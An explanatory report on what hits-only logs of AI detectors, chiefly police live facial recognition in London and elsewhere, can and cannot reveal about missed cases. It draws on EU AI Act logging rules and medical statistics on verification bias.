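# What logs that record only hits can and cannot reveal about AI failures

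## Logs that record only hits

Many AI systems are detectors, which go through a long stream of cases and react to a few of them. Examples include street cameras that look for wanted people, spam filters, software that screens scans for tumours, and classifiers that check requests to a chatbot. A case on which the system reacts, or fires, is a hit, whether or not the system was right to fire. Every other case is a non-hit. Operators tend to keep a hits-only log, which has a detailed entry for each hit and little or nothing for the non-hits.

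A log that records only hits directly covers one of a detector's two kinds of error. If the system fires on something it should have left alone (a false alert), the log has an entry that someone can look up, but if it fails to fire on something it should have caught (a miss), there is no entry. Statisticians have long dealt with similar gaps in work on incomplete data and medical tests. With the right extra data, or an assumption that someone is willing to defend, it is possible to learn a fair amount about the misses.

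### A police record of face matches

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition on the city's streets. Cameras film passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the likeness is strong enough, the system alerts officers. The force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has a row for each of the nearly 300 deployments from 6 January to 16 October.

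Each row has sixteen columns, starting with the place, date, duration and purpose. The next column gives the watchlist size, which ranged from 14,874 to 18,800 over those months. It is followed by the minimum threshold, the similarity score a face must reach before the system raises an alert, which was 0.64 in every row. Essex Police, which also uses live facial recognition, says on its website that a higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but also finds fewer of the people on the list. The London record then gives the total number of alerts, the numbers of true and false alerts, each split into confirmed and unconfirmed, and the false alert rate. Three columns count the alerts that led to an arrest, some other outcome or no action. The last column gives an estimate of the number of faces seen.

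Three rows give an idea of the range. The true alerts here include the unconfirmed ones.

| Deployment in 2026 | Watchlist size | Alerts | True alerts | False alerts | Faces seen (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Road, Wood Green, 18 March | 17,338 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 31,360 |
| Kensington Park Road, 31 August | 18,681 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 59,184 |
| Curtain Road, Shoreditch, 21 August | 18,231 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,953 |

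At Curtain Road, the cameras ran for three hours and 22 minutes and the system raised no alert. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, or perhaps five people on it did and the software scored each of them at 0.60, too low to trigger an alert. The row in the log would be the same in both cases.

None of the sixteen columns records people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. The police could not fill in such a column, because they would first have to find out who those people were. Essex Police publishes similar figures for its own deployments, with the same gap.

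The columns that do exist need careful reading. In the Wood Green row, two false alerts among 31,360 faces give a false alert rate of 0.006%, but those two make up 9% of the 22 alerts. The table also counts every unconfirmed alert as true and none as false, which favours the system. Some rows contain errors. The Bromley row for 29 September has seven alerts and four arrests, but zeros in all the columns for true and false alerts. The Uxbridge row for 1 October gives one false alert in 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, a hundredth of the correct figure.

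### The two-by-two table

A made-up example in which we know the truth about everyone can show what the missing column would have held. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera and 30 of them are on the watchlist. Those 30 are the real cases, which the system should catch. We can sort the passers-by into four groups by whether the system flagged them and whether they are on the watchlist.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
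|---|---|---|---|
| System fired (hits) | 24 true hits | 1 false alert | 25 |
| System did not fire (non-hits) | 6 misses | 19,969 correct non-hits | 19,975 |
| Total | 30 | 19,970 | 20,000 |

The usual measures of a detector are all ratios of these counts. Sensitivity, which people who test face recognition call the true positive identification rate, is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 24 of 30, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of real cases it misses, 6 of 30, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of cases that are not real but that the system flags, 1 of 19,970, or about 0.005%. Precision is the share of hits that are true hits, 24 of 25, or 96%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real, 30 of 20,000, or 0.15%.

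Precision and sensitivity are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same 24 correct alerts. "96% of alerts were correct" can be misread as "the system found 96% of the wanted people", but in this example it found 80%. Precision uses only the top row of the table, which a hits-only log preserves. Calculating sensitivity also requires the number of wanted people the system missed, which is 6 here and which the log leaves out.

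Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system got right, does not solve this problem. It is 99.97% here, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.85%, because almost no one who walks past is someone the police are looking for.

The false alert rate in the police record is very nearly the false positive rate. It divides false alerts by all passers-by, whereas the false positive rate leaves out those who are on the watchlist. The difference is tiny when they are a fraction of a percent of the crowd.

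### Three kinds of log

How much of the table an analyst can rebuild depends on what the operator kept. Take the same 20,000 people.

The most basic log (kind A) records the 25 hits but not how many people walked past, which could have been 500 or five million. Once someone has checked each hit, the top row is complete, but the bottom row is missing entirely. Statisticians call such data *truncated*, meaning that cases on one side of a cut-off are left out of the data set and not even counted.

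The European Commission's public database of content moderation decisions is a large example of a log that records only hits. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes or restricts a post must state its reasons, and the Commission collects these statements. The database has no entries for posts that platforms left alone, and no count of them.

If the operator also counts everything that went through the system (kind B), the log has 25 hits and a total of 20,000, which leaves 19,975 non-hits. These are *censored* data. The analyst knows that each non-hit happened and scored below the threshold, but the log doesn't keep the score or the face. Similarly, if a thermometer stops at 42 degrees and a nurse writes down "42 or more", the reading is censored. If the nurse threw away those patients' charts, the data would be truncated.

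In a log of kind C, the operator keeps all 20,000 entries, each with its image and score, but someone has established the truth only for the 25 hits. The problem is now one of *missing* data, specifically missing labels. Medicine has many records like this, such as when a hospital stores every scan but takes biopsies only from patients whose scans looked suspicious. In medicine, the error that arises when a test's own result decides who gets the definitive check is called verification bias.

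A log with a total and a log with every output initially give the same entries in the two-by-two table: 24, 1, and 19,975 not divided between the last two cells. If the images are stored, someone can later check some of the 19,975 by eye, which a bare count does not allow.

Sometimes a setting determines which kind of log a customer can keep. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens the text going into and out of language models, returns the details of its interventions by default. A customer who stores those responses and counts requests has a record of the hits and the total number of requests. A customer who chooses the fuller output, which includes the checks that detected nothing, and stores it with the text has a record of every case.

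The Metropolitan Police record is of kind B, hits with a total, so its non-hits are censored. It is an imperfect example. The public version adds up the alerts for each deployment, whereas an internal log would have a separate entry for each alert. The total is an estimate of the faces the cameras captured, so it may leave out someone who passed under an umbrella.

The total number of faces is also the wrong denominator for a miss rate. The right one is the number of watchlist members who came by, which is 30 in the made-up table and can't be worked out from a count of 20,000 faces. The size of the watchlist is no substitute. On Kensington Park Road there were 43 alerts against a list of 18,681, but the other 18,638 people can't all be counted as misses, because nearly all of them were presumably somewhere else that day.

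### Why operators discard the non-hits

It would be easy to read all this as carelessness, or as a way of hiding failures. The ordinary reasons are better than that.

The first is data protection. A face template is the set of numbers that software computes from a face to compare it with others. It is sensitive information, and the police have no interest in nearly all the people who pass their cameras. According to Essex Police, its system deletes the biometric data of people who are not on the watchlist in under a second and blurs those people on the operators' screen. The force deletes the watchlist itself within 24 hours of a deployment. It keeps details of the people who set off an alert, and CCTV footage of the area for up to 31 days. It also allows itself to keep data for an evaluation if it documents this.

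The website describes the deletion rule in two ways. According to one passage, the system discards the image of anyone who is not on the watchlist. According to another, it deletes the data of anyone whose face it has not *matched* with the watchlist. These rules have the same result for almost everybody, but they differ for a wanted person whom the software fails to recognise. That person is on the watchlist, but the system deletes their data anyway because it relies only on its own match score. The privacy rule, meant to protect strangers, therefore also deletes the system's own evidence of every miss. The CCTV footage survives for some weeks, and in principle someone could search it again, but after the first day they would have to reconstruct the watchlist first.

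Another reason to log only hits is cost. The Wood Green deployment scanned about 1,400 faces for every alert, so a log of every face would have had about 1,400 times as many entries as a log of alerts. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces part of a draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, whose drafters point out that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow a system down.

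Most operators keep a log so that they can explain a particular decision afterwards. If someone officers stopped complains or sues, the force will need the image, the watchlist entry and the names of the officers who looked at the match. Nobody demands an explanation for not having been stopped. Entries on the hits are therefore enough to account for the officers' actions, but not to measure how well the system works.

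### What European law requires

Both purposes appear in the same article of the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets duties according to risk and lists remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, as a high-risk use. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not bind the London or Essex police. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the record-keeping rules as enacted in 2024. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime.

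Paragraph 2 requires those records to cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may present a risk, to providers' monitoring after they have sold a system, and to users' monitoring of it in operation. Paragraph 3 sets a minimum for remote biometric identification. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, and the identity of the people who verified the results. It must also include "the input data for which the search has led to a match", so the minimum for input data is a hits-only log.

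So a supplier of face recognition could record only matches and still meet every item in paragraph 3. It is less clear whether that would also satisfy paragraph 2. The words "at a minimum" suggest that paragraph 3 adds to the general duty rather than replacing it, and it is hard to see how anyone could monitor a detector's performance after sale with no information on what it misses. But paragraph 2 concerns "events", and a supplier could argue that a face that matched nobody is not an event.

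Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, but it exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. The data missing from hit-only logs may therefore be hardest to obtain in policing, where people worry about it most.

For systems outside biometrics, engineers seem to read paragraph 2 broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers, recommends an inference log, which would record every case by adding an entry each time the model produces an output. The log is meant partly to let providers detect a change in the kind of input the system receives. The guide does not cover remote biometric identification.

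None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved the date for remote biometric identification and the other uses on the same list to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, such as police forces, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant change.

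The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published for the purpose, are presumed to comply with the law. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) counted one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its European companion, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, notes that EN 18229-1 has special provisions for remote biometric identification.

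ISO/IEC 24970 does not settle whether to log non-hits. In the 2025 draft that iTeh Standards reproduces, the choice of what to log depends on risk. Logging may be continuous, or it may be conditional, with an entry only when something crosses a threshold. A hits-only log is conditional, and a supplier that kept one would at least have to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits it set for reasons of privacy or storage.

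The draft is much stronger on failures that a machine can detect. Most of the information that VDE says logs must capture under the draft concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, retries and recovery steps. A miss, however, has no error code. The draft's definition of an error, a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, would include a wanted person with a score of 0.60. But the software has no access to the true value, so it cannot tell that person from any other passer-by.

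The most demanding document, AESIA (2025), is a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency and has no legal force. It includes a worked example of a biometric system that records attendance at work. The suggested log has the four items from paragraph 3 and several more, including the camera used, the place, any software updates, and the result of each identification ("whether a match was made" and with what confidence). A field for whether a match was made is useful only if the log also covers attempts that produced no match.

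Even so, the suggested log would not fully record every case. The agency describes the stored image as the one for which the search returned a match, so the log would keep a score but no face for a non-hit. An analyst could see how many people scored just under the threshold, but not who they were. This hardly matters in an office, where an employee whom the system fails to recognise will notice and report it. It matters more on a street, where the only person in a position to report a miss is the one the police are looking for, who is unlikely to do so.

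## What the hits determine, and why the miss rate is not among them

If someone checks the true identity of the person flagged in each alert, a hits-only log gives the system's precision and, with a count of all cases, a close estimate of the false positive rate. If the log includes scores, it also shows the exact effect of making the system stricter. It does not give the miss rate, and keeping the same kind of log for longer would not help.

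### What a checked log gives

According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, so its precision was 99.5%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the force counts every unconfirmed alert as true in its 2026 deployment log. If the yearly totals follow the same rule, a few of the other 2,067 alerts could also have been false.

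Arrest numbers can't replace this check, because a correct alert may not lead to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a statement about the report, gives 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of alerts. But the watchlist also includes people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them and find they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025), the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. That can be true even with 99.5% precision, since precision measures only the share of flagged people who were on the watchlist.

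The 10 false alerts come to 0.0003% of all faces scanned, the figure in the force's statement, and 0.48% of alerts. Both figures are correct. A commuter who wants to know the chance of setting off an alert by mistake needs the first, and an officer who has just received an alert needs the second. The South West Londoner, a local news site, used the share of alerts and got 0.56% for 2025, probably because it covered a slightly different period.

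The crowd also affects the two rates differently. Suppose the police had scanned just as many people in places with a tenth as many wanted people. Strangers would still resemble someone on the list about as often, so there would again be about 10 false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces. But there would be only about 207 correct alerts, so false alerts would make up 4.6% of the total. Differences in precision between police forces can therefore partly reflect differences in their crowds.

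In November 2026, Civil Liberties Australia disputed how Western Australia Police had calculated the error rate of a five-month facial recognition trial, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The police had nine false alerts in 1,380,882 scans and gave the rate as 0.00065%. To find the share of alerts that were false, we would need the total number of alerts. The police reported 278 outcomes, made up of 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 people located for a welfare check. If each outcome came from one correct alert, and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were false. But at the Perth Royal Show, arrests and encounters with sex offenders accounted for only 10 of the 15 alerts, so 278 may undercount the correct alerts.

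The 0.0003% is 10 false alerts out of all 3.1 million faces, but the false positive rate counts only the faces of people who were not on the list. The two are close only if wanted people are rare in the crowd. If nearly all of the faces belonged to wanted people, the true rate would be much higher. Even assuming only that at least half belonged to people who were not on the list, though, the true rate is at most double the published one.

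The log also gives a minimum number of real cases. The 2,067 correct alerts mean that people on the list passed the cameras at least 2,067 times, counting any repeat passes by the same person, and possibly many more. They therefore account for at least 0.066% of the faces.

Finally, the log contains examples of how false alerts arise. An entry with the camera image, the watchlist photo and the score is often enough to work out whether, for example, the system confused two relatives or relied on a poor photo. The people wrongly flagged can also describe what happened, whereas the system's misses have left no comparable witnesses. In February 2024 the London system wrongly identified a man called Shaun Thompson. The South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch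 are now challenging the police in court.

### Stricter and looser thresholds

If a log keeps each hit's score, the operator can also use it to predict the effect of raising the threshold.

In the made-up crowd of 20,000, a threshold of 0.64 gave 24 correct alerts and one false alert. The force wants to know what a threshold of 0.68 would have done. Any face that scores at least 0.68 also scores at least 0.64, so every alert under the stricter rule is already in the log. The analyst deletes the entries below 0.68 and counts the rest. If that removes the false alert and three of the correct ones, 21 correct alerts remain.

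| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 24 or more | 1 or more | unknown | unknown |
| 0.64 (in use) | 24 | 1 | 96% | unknown |
| 0.68 | 21 | 0 | 100% | 87.5% of its value at 0.64 |

The bottom right cell describes a change in sensitivity, even though nobody can measure sensitivity itself. Both thresholds apply to the same crowd, so the unknown number of listed people who walked past cancels when we divide one sensitivity by the other, leaving 21 divided by 24, or 87.5%. If 30 listed people walked past, the stricter threshold lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and if 240 did, from 10% to 8.75%. In both cases, the force misses an eighth of the people it now finds.

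The log cannot show what a lower threshold would do. At 0.60 the system would also flag everyone who scored between 0.60 and 0.64, and the log has no entries for them. There might be none or thousands, and they might be wanted people or strangers. A force that suspects it is failing to flag wanted people would want to know the effect of lowering the threshold.

An operator can avoid this limit by recording at one threshold and alerting at a higher one. If the system logged every face above 0.55 but alerted officers only above 0.64, the log would show which faces would have triggered an alert at any threshold down to 0.55. But the police would also store the faces of more people who only look a bit like someone on the list.

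The result for stricter thresholds holds only for the same faces, photos and software, since a new version of the software would score everybody afresh. Over a long period it is only approximate, because an arrest in March changes who walks past the cameras in April. The calculation also requires individual scores, which the public London log leaves out, so outsiders cannot do it.

### Two crowds with the same log

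A log cannot determine the miss rate if two situations with different miss rates would produce the same log.

In both situations, 20,000 people walk past the camera, including the same stranger who sets off a false alert. In one, 24 people are on the watchlist and the software recognises them all. In the other, 240 are on the watchlist, but the police have good photos of only 24. The photos of the other 216 are old or blurred, and those people score below the threshold.

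| | Crowd with 24 listed people | Crowd with 240 listed people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces seen (in the log) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct alerts (in the log) | 24 | 24 |
| False alerts (in the log) | 1 | 1 |
| Misses (not in the log) | 0 | 216 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 90% |

The two crowds produce the same log entries, so any method of calculating the miss rate from the log gives the same answer for both. The true rates are 0% and 90%, so that answer must be wrong for at least one crowd, and nothing in the log shows which.

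More data of the same kind would not help. If the police came back for a hundred days and each crowd behaved the same way every day, each log would have a hundred times as many entries, but the two logs would still match. Statisticians say that the miss rate is *not identified* by such data, meaning that even an unlimited amount would not determine it.

Real logs also include scores, which this table omits. If we assume that scores vary smoothly across the threshold, and many correct alerts barely cleared it, it is sensible to infer that other wanted people probably fell just short. In the example, though, the 24 people could have identical scores in both crowds, because their photos are the same, while the 216 people with bad photos score far lower. Ruling that out takes some knowledge from outside the alerts, either of the photos or of how face scores usually behave.

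### How wide the range is

With a total count of cases, the log does limit the miss rate to a range. Call the number of true hits *t*, the number of non-hits *n* and the unknown number of misses *m*. The system either caught or missed each real case, so there are *t* + *m* real cases, and

miss rate = *m* / (*m* + *t*) = 1 − *t* / (*m* + *t*).

As *m* grows, the fraction being subtracted shrinks, so the miss rate rises. The value of *m* can range from 0, if every non-hit was correct, to *n*, if every non-hit was a miss, so the miss rate must lie between 0 and *n* / (*n* + *t*). A crowd with any whole number of misses from 0 to *n* would leave the same log, so no calculation on the log alone can narrow the range.

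For London's year, *t* is 2,067 and *n* is 3,147,436 minus 2,077, or 3,145,359. The upper limit is 3,145,359 divided by 3,147,426, or 99.93%, so the police record is consistent with any miss rate from 0 to 99.93%. If the police had not counted the faces, the upper limit would be 100%, so the count narrows the range by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The size of the watchlist can lower the upper limit on the miss rate slightly. At Kensington Park Road, the system made 43 correct alerts among 59,184 faces, so the miss rate was at most 99.93%. If we assume that nobody on the watchlist of 18,681 people walked past twice, the system missed at most 18,638 people, and the limit falls to 99.77%.

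The formula is more useful for detectors that fire often. Imagine a spam filter that blocks 800 of 1,000 messages, 790 of them correctly. Even if all 200 messages it let through were spam, it would have missed 200 of 990 spam messages, or about 20%. The formula is far less useful for police cameras, because their non-hits vastly outnumber their hits.

If at most one face in a hundred belonged to someone on the list, the false positive rate is known to within about 1% of its value, but the miss rate could still be anything up to 93%. The miss rate is calculated over only the faces of listed people, and there could be as many as 31,000 of those (one percent of roughly three million), about fifteen times as many as the system caught.

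If we knew the exact prevalence, we could calculate the miss rate. Multiplying the prevalence by the total gives the number of real cases, and subtracting the true hits leaves the misses. The next table does this for the London year, using invented prevalence values.

| Faces belonging to listed people | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066% (the minimum) | 2,067 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.07% | 2,203 | 136 | 6% |
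| 0.1% | 3,147 | 1,080 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 6,295 | 4,228 | 67% |
| 1% | 31,474 | 29,407 | 93% |

The estimate of prevalence would have to be very accurate. Raising it from 0.07% to 0.1%, a difference of three faces in 10,000, raises the calculated miss rate from 6% to 34%.

London has about nine million inhabitants, and the watchlists of 2026 had up to 18,800 names, so about one Londoner in 500 would be on the list if everyone on it lived in the city. If they also walked past the cameras as often as other people do, prevalence would be 0.2% and the system would have missed two thirds of them. But some of them have probably left London or are in prison, and others may avoid the police vans, which would lower prevalence. The police also choose places where they expect to find wanted people, which would raise it. The true prevalence could be well below 0.2% or above it, and the estimated miss rate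 depends on this rough guess.

### Claims of accuracy

Police forces publish claims that seem to describe the whole system. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported that Sussex Police called their live facial recognition "100 percent" accurate in early 2026. The system had scanned 180,000 faces and raised 61 alerts, all of them correct.

The 100% is the precision. From the same numbers, the miss rate could be as high as 179,939 divided by 180,000, or 99.97%. Sussex could have found every wanted person who walked past, or as few as about one in 3,000.

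Even as a statement about precision, 100% is a little strong for 61 alerts. A system that gets one alert in 30 wrong would still produce 61 correct ones in a row about one time in eight, if the errors are independent. Doubt about the precision will shrink as Sussex collects more alerts, but doubt about the miss rate will not.

The British Transport Police had the opposite experience. In a six-month trial at London stations, they scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). The trial cost £320,000, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

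The system produced one false alert per 500,000 faces, or 0.0002%, which is better than the Metropolitan Police's rate, but its precision was zero because none of its alerts were correct.

Because there were no true hits, the miss rate is either undefined or 100%. If nobody on the watchlist passed through the stations, there was nobody to miss, and the rate is zero divided by zero. If even one listed person passed, the system missed everyone it should have caught. The log would look the same in both cases, as with the silent cameras at Curtain Road.

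The result looks odd compared with the Metropolitan Police's deployments on London's streets, which had one correct alert for about every 1,500 faces. At that rate, the stations would have produced more than 300 correct alerts. Either the railway police's list or their crowds differed greatly from those on the streets, or their system worked much worse, or both.

A headline in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), calls the trial a failure. The same article quotes Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, who told the Guardian that the technology is known to work but that results depend on the place, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and how likely the people on it are to be there. Sampson may be right, but the evidence that the technology works has to come from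 outside this trial. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announces the next stage.

The trial would have been far more informative if the police had known that just five listed people had walked past the cameras. A system with a sensitivity of 80% would miss all five only about three times in 10,000, if each miss is independent, so the lack of alerts would have been strong evidence that this system's sensitivity was much lower. Researchers can get this information by putting volunteers on the watchlist, as some tests of police systems have done.

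### When nobody checks the hits

So far the top row of the two-by-two table has been complete because someone checked the alerts. An audit in New York describes a police force where alerts sometimes went unchecked.

The New York Police Department (NYPD) mostly uses face recognition after a crime. Its policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes comparing a photo from an investigation with a gallery of arrest and parole photos. The software returns a list of people who look similar, and a trained analyst decides whether any of them is a possible match. A match that goes on to detectives is the counterpart of a street alert.

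On 17 November 2026 New York City's Department of Investigation published a report by its inspector general for the police. The report found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's surveillance technology law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). A colleague must review each facial recognition match, and a supervisor must approve it, before detectives receive it. In one division, about a third of searches reportedly skipped the supervisor's approval.

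The number of searches in that third is uncertain. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, attributes about 26,000 searches in 2025 to the Intelligence Division and says that a third of them had no supervisor's review. Five days later, CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) attributed the 26,000 to another unit, the Facial Identification Section, but still gave about 8,700 unreviewed searches for the Intelligence Division. That is a third of 26,000, so the figure is right only if all the searches were that division's. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter requesting an investigation, describes an Intelligence Division unit that searches separately from the Facial Identification Section. This fits the later article's account of the units and casts doubt on the 8,700.

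Unchecked hits also make precision uncertain. Suppose a force has 9,000 matches, checks 6,000 of them and finds that 5,400 were right. Precision among the checked matches is 90%, but precision across all 9,000 could be anywhere from 60%, if every unchecked match was wrong, to 93%, if every one was right. It is 90% only if the unchecked matches are as accurate as the checked ones. That would be a bold assumption in New York, because the searches without review reportedly come from one division, which may work on different cases with different photos.

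A supervisor's approval is also a weaker check than London officers stopping someone and asking who they are, because the supervisor looks at the same two photos as the analyst. CaraComp reports that investigators also broke department policy by searching with photos of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect. A reviewer might then correctly confirm that the match looks like the stand-in, although neither person in the photos is the suspect.

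Evidence from outside the photos exposed one false match. In April 2025, after a face recognition search, police arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness. Williams told CBS that the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days, and prosecutors continued the case after his lawyers had presented evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed. According to The Chief, the Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. That count is a minimum, for much the same reason as the 2,067 in London, since it leaves out anyone whose case never reached the society's lawyers.

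The department may not have a better figure. Records obtained by campaigners indicate that it stopped tracking the accuracy of its face recognition in 2015 after finding the error rates too high, according to CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*. Its policy has since cited major improvements in the technology, which could well be real but do not show how many of the department's own matches were right.

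## Checking a sample of the negatives

A hospital that stores every scan still can't tell from its files how many tumours the scans missed, because it normally takes biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious. It can estimate the number by also checking some of the other patients for tumours, and medical statisticians have worked out how to combine the results from the two groups. The same method applies to any detector whose operator keeps some non-hits. Misses are usually rare among the non-hits, so the operator needs many checks, and they have to be very accurate.

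### Five hundred patients

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes an invented cancer screening programme in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Doctors strongly recommend that these patients have a biopsy, and 75 agree. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway.

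| | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan (hit) | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan (non-hit) | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Calculating sensitivity from only the patients who had a biopsy gives a figure that is too high, an error called verification bias. The biopsies found 55 cancers, and 50 of those patients had an abnormal scan, which gives a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the doctors found most of the cancers that the scan caught and few of those it missed.

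In 1983, the journal *Biometrics* published Begg and Greenes's method for correcting the sensitivity. It applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50, or two thirds, had cancer. If the same fraction holds for all 100 patients with abnormal scans, about 67 of them had cancer. Of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 5, or 12.5%, had cancer, which suggests 50 cancers among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a corrected sensitivity of 57%.

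The correction also raises the share of cancer-free patients who had a normal scan, from 35 of 60 (58%) among those biopsied to 350 of 383 (91%). In the corrected figures, the scan misses more than 40% of cancers and raises few false alarms, rather than finding nearly every cancer and raising many.

Another way to do the same calculation is to give each biopsied patient a weight. A patient with an abnormal scan had a 75% chance of a biopsy, so each one who had it stands for 1 divided by 0.75, or 1.33 patients. A patient with a normal scan had a 10% chance and stands for 10. The 50 cancers that the scan caught then count as 67, and the 5 that it missed count as 50. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In symbols, if π is the chance that someone checks a given case,

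sensitivity = (sum of 1/π over the checked real cases that were hits) / (sum of 1/π over all the checked real cases).

The weights can differ from one patient to the next, so the method also works when the chance of a check depends on more than a yes-or-no result.

The correction can be large in real studies too. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. Only 78 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries called an angiogram. Those 78 included 62.5% of the patients with a positive ultrasound and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The ultrasound's sensitivity is 74% when calculated from those 78 patients alone, and 24% after the correction.

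### Who gets checked

The correction is reliable only if the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans are typical of all 400. Suppose doctors picked those 40 because they had felt a lump in each, and only 2% of the other 360 have cancer. Then the scan missed about 12 cancers, not 50, and its sensitivity is about 85%.

The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three ways in which data can go missing, and the literature on medical tests has adopted his terms. If a lottery among all 500 patients had decided who had a biopsy, the other results would be *missing completely at random*, and the simple calculation would be right on average. If the chance of a biopsy depends only on things in the records, such as the scan result, the results are *missing at random*. Patients with abnormal scans are still much more likely to have a biopsy, but chance alone decides who has one among patients with the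 same records, so the correction is valid. If the choice also depends on something that bears on the disease but isn't in the records, like the lump, the results are *missing not at random*, and the correction can be wrong by any amount.

De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that nobody can tell from the data alone whether the missing results are missing at random, because the test would require the information that nobody recorded. The ultrasound study gives some reason to doubt that they are. Of the 28 patients with a negative ultrasound who had an angiogram, 15 had the disease. That is a very high rate for people with a negative result, and their doctors may have sent them for an angiogram because of worrying symptoms. If so, the 24% is too low.

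Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the data give only a range for sensitivity. For the 500 scans, the lowest possible value is 12%, if all 360 unchecked patients with normal scans have cancer and none of the 25 with abnormal scans do. The highest is 94%, in the opposite case. The same calculation for the ultrasound gives 10% to 83%.

If the hospital has also recorded each patient's age, symptoms and other test results, an analyst can use them to estimate the chance that a patient was checked, or the chance that a patient has the disease. Alonzo describes "doubly robust" methods that combine the two estimates and give the right answer in a large enough study if either one is correct.

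No method of this kind works unless every sort of case has some chance of a check. If the chance is 10%, a checked case stands for ten. If it is one in a million, the checked case stands for a million, which makes for a wild estimate but still a valid one on average. If it is zero, there is no checked case to multiply, and the weight would be one divided by zero. A hits-only log is in this position, because every non-hit has a zero chance of a check. Reweighting the hits can't make up for that, however many of them there are. (The two crowds with identical logs and different miss rates demonstrate the same thing.)

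*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a tutorial by Arifin and Yusof, lists one method for studies in which doctors checked none of the patients who tested negative. It uses an estimate of prevalence from outside the data to supply the missing information.

### Why precision survives

Precision does not have this problem, as Alonzo shows with an example of 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom are ill. The test catches 80 of them and gives 90 false alarms. Doctors check all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, and find 2 of the 20 misses.

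| | True value | Among the checked patients |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80 of 170, or 47% | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 80 of 82, or 98% |

Precision is calculated only from hits. If the doctors had checked a random half of the positive results, they would have found about 40 ill patients among 85, and the precision would have been about the same. Sensitivity compares ill patients who tested positive with ill patients who tested negative, so it depends on how thoroughly the doctors searched each group.

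De Groot and colleagues note that estimates of precision are biased if something other than the test result influences which hits get checked. That may have happened with the New York police matches that skipped a supervisor's approval.

### One patient more or less

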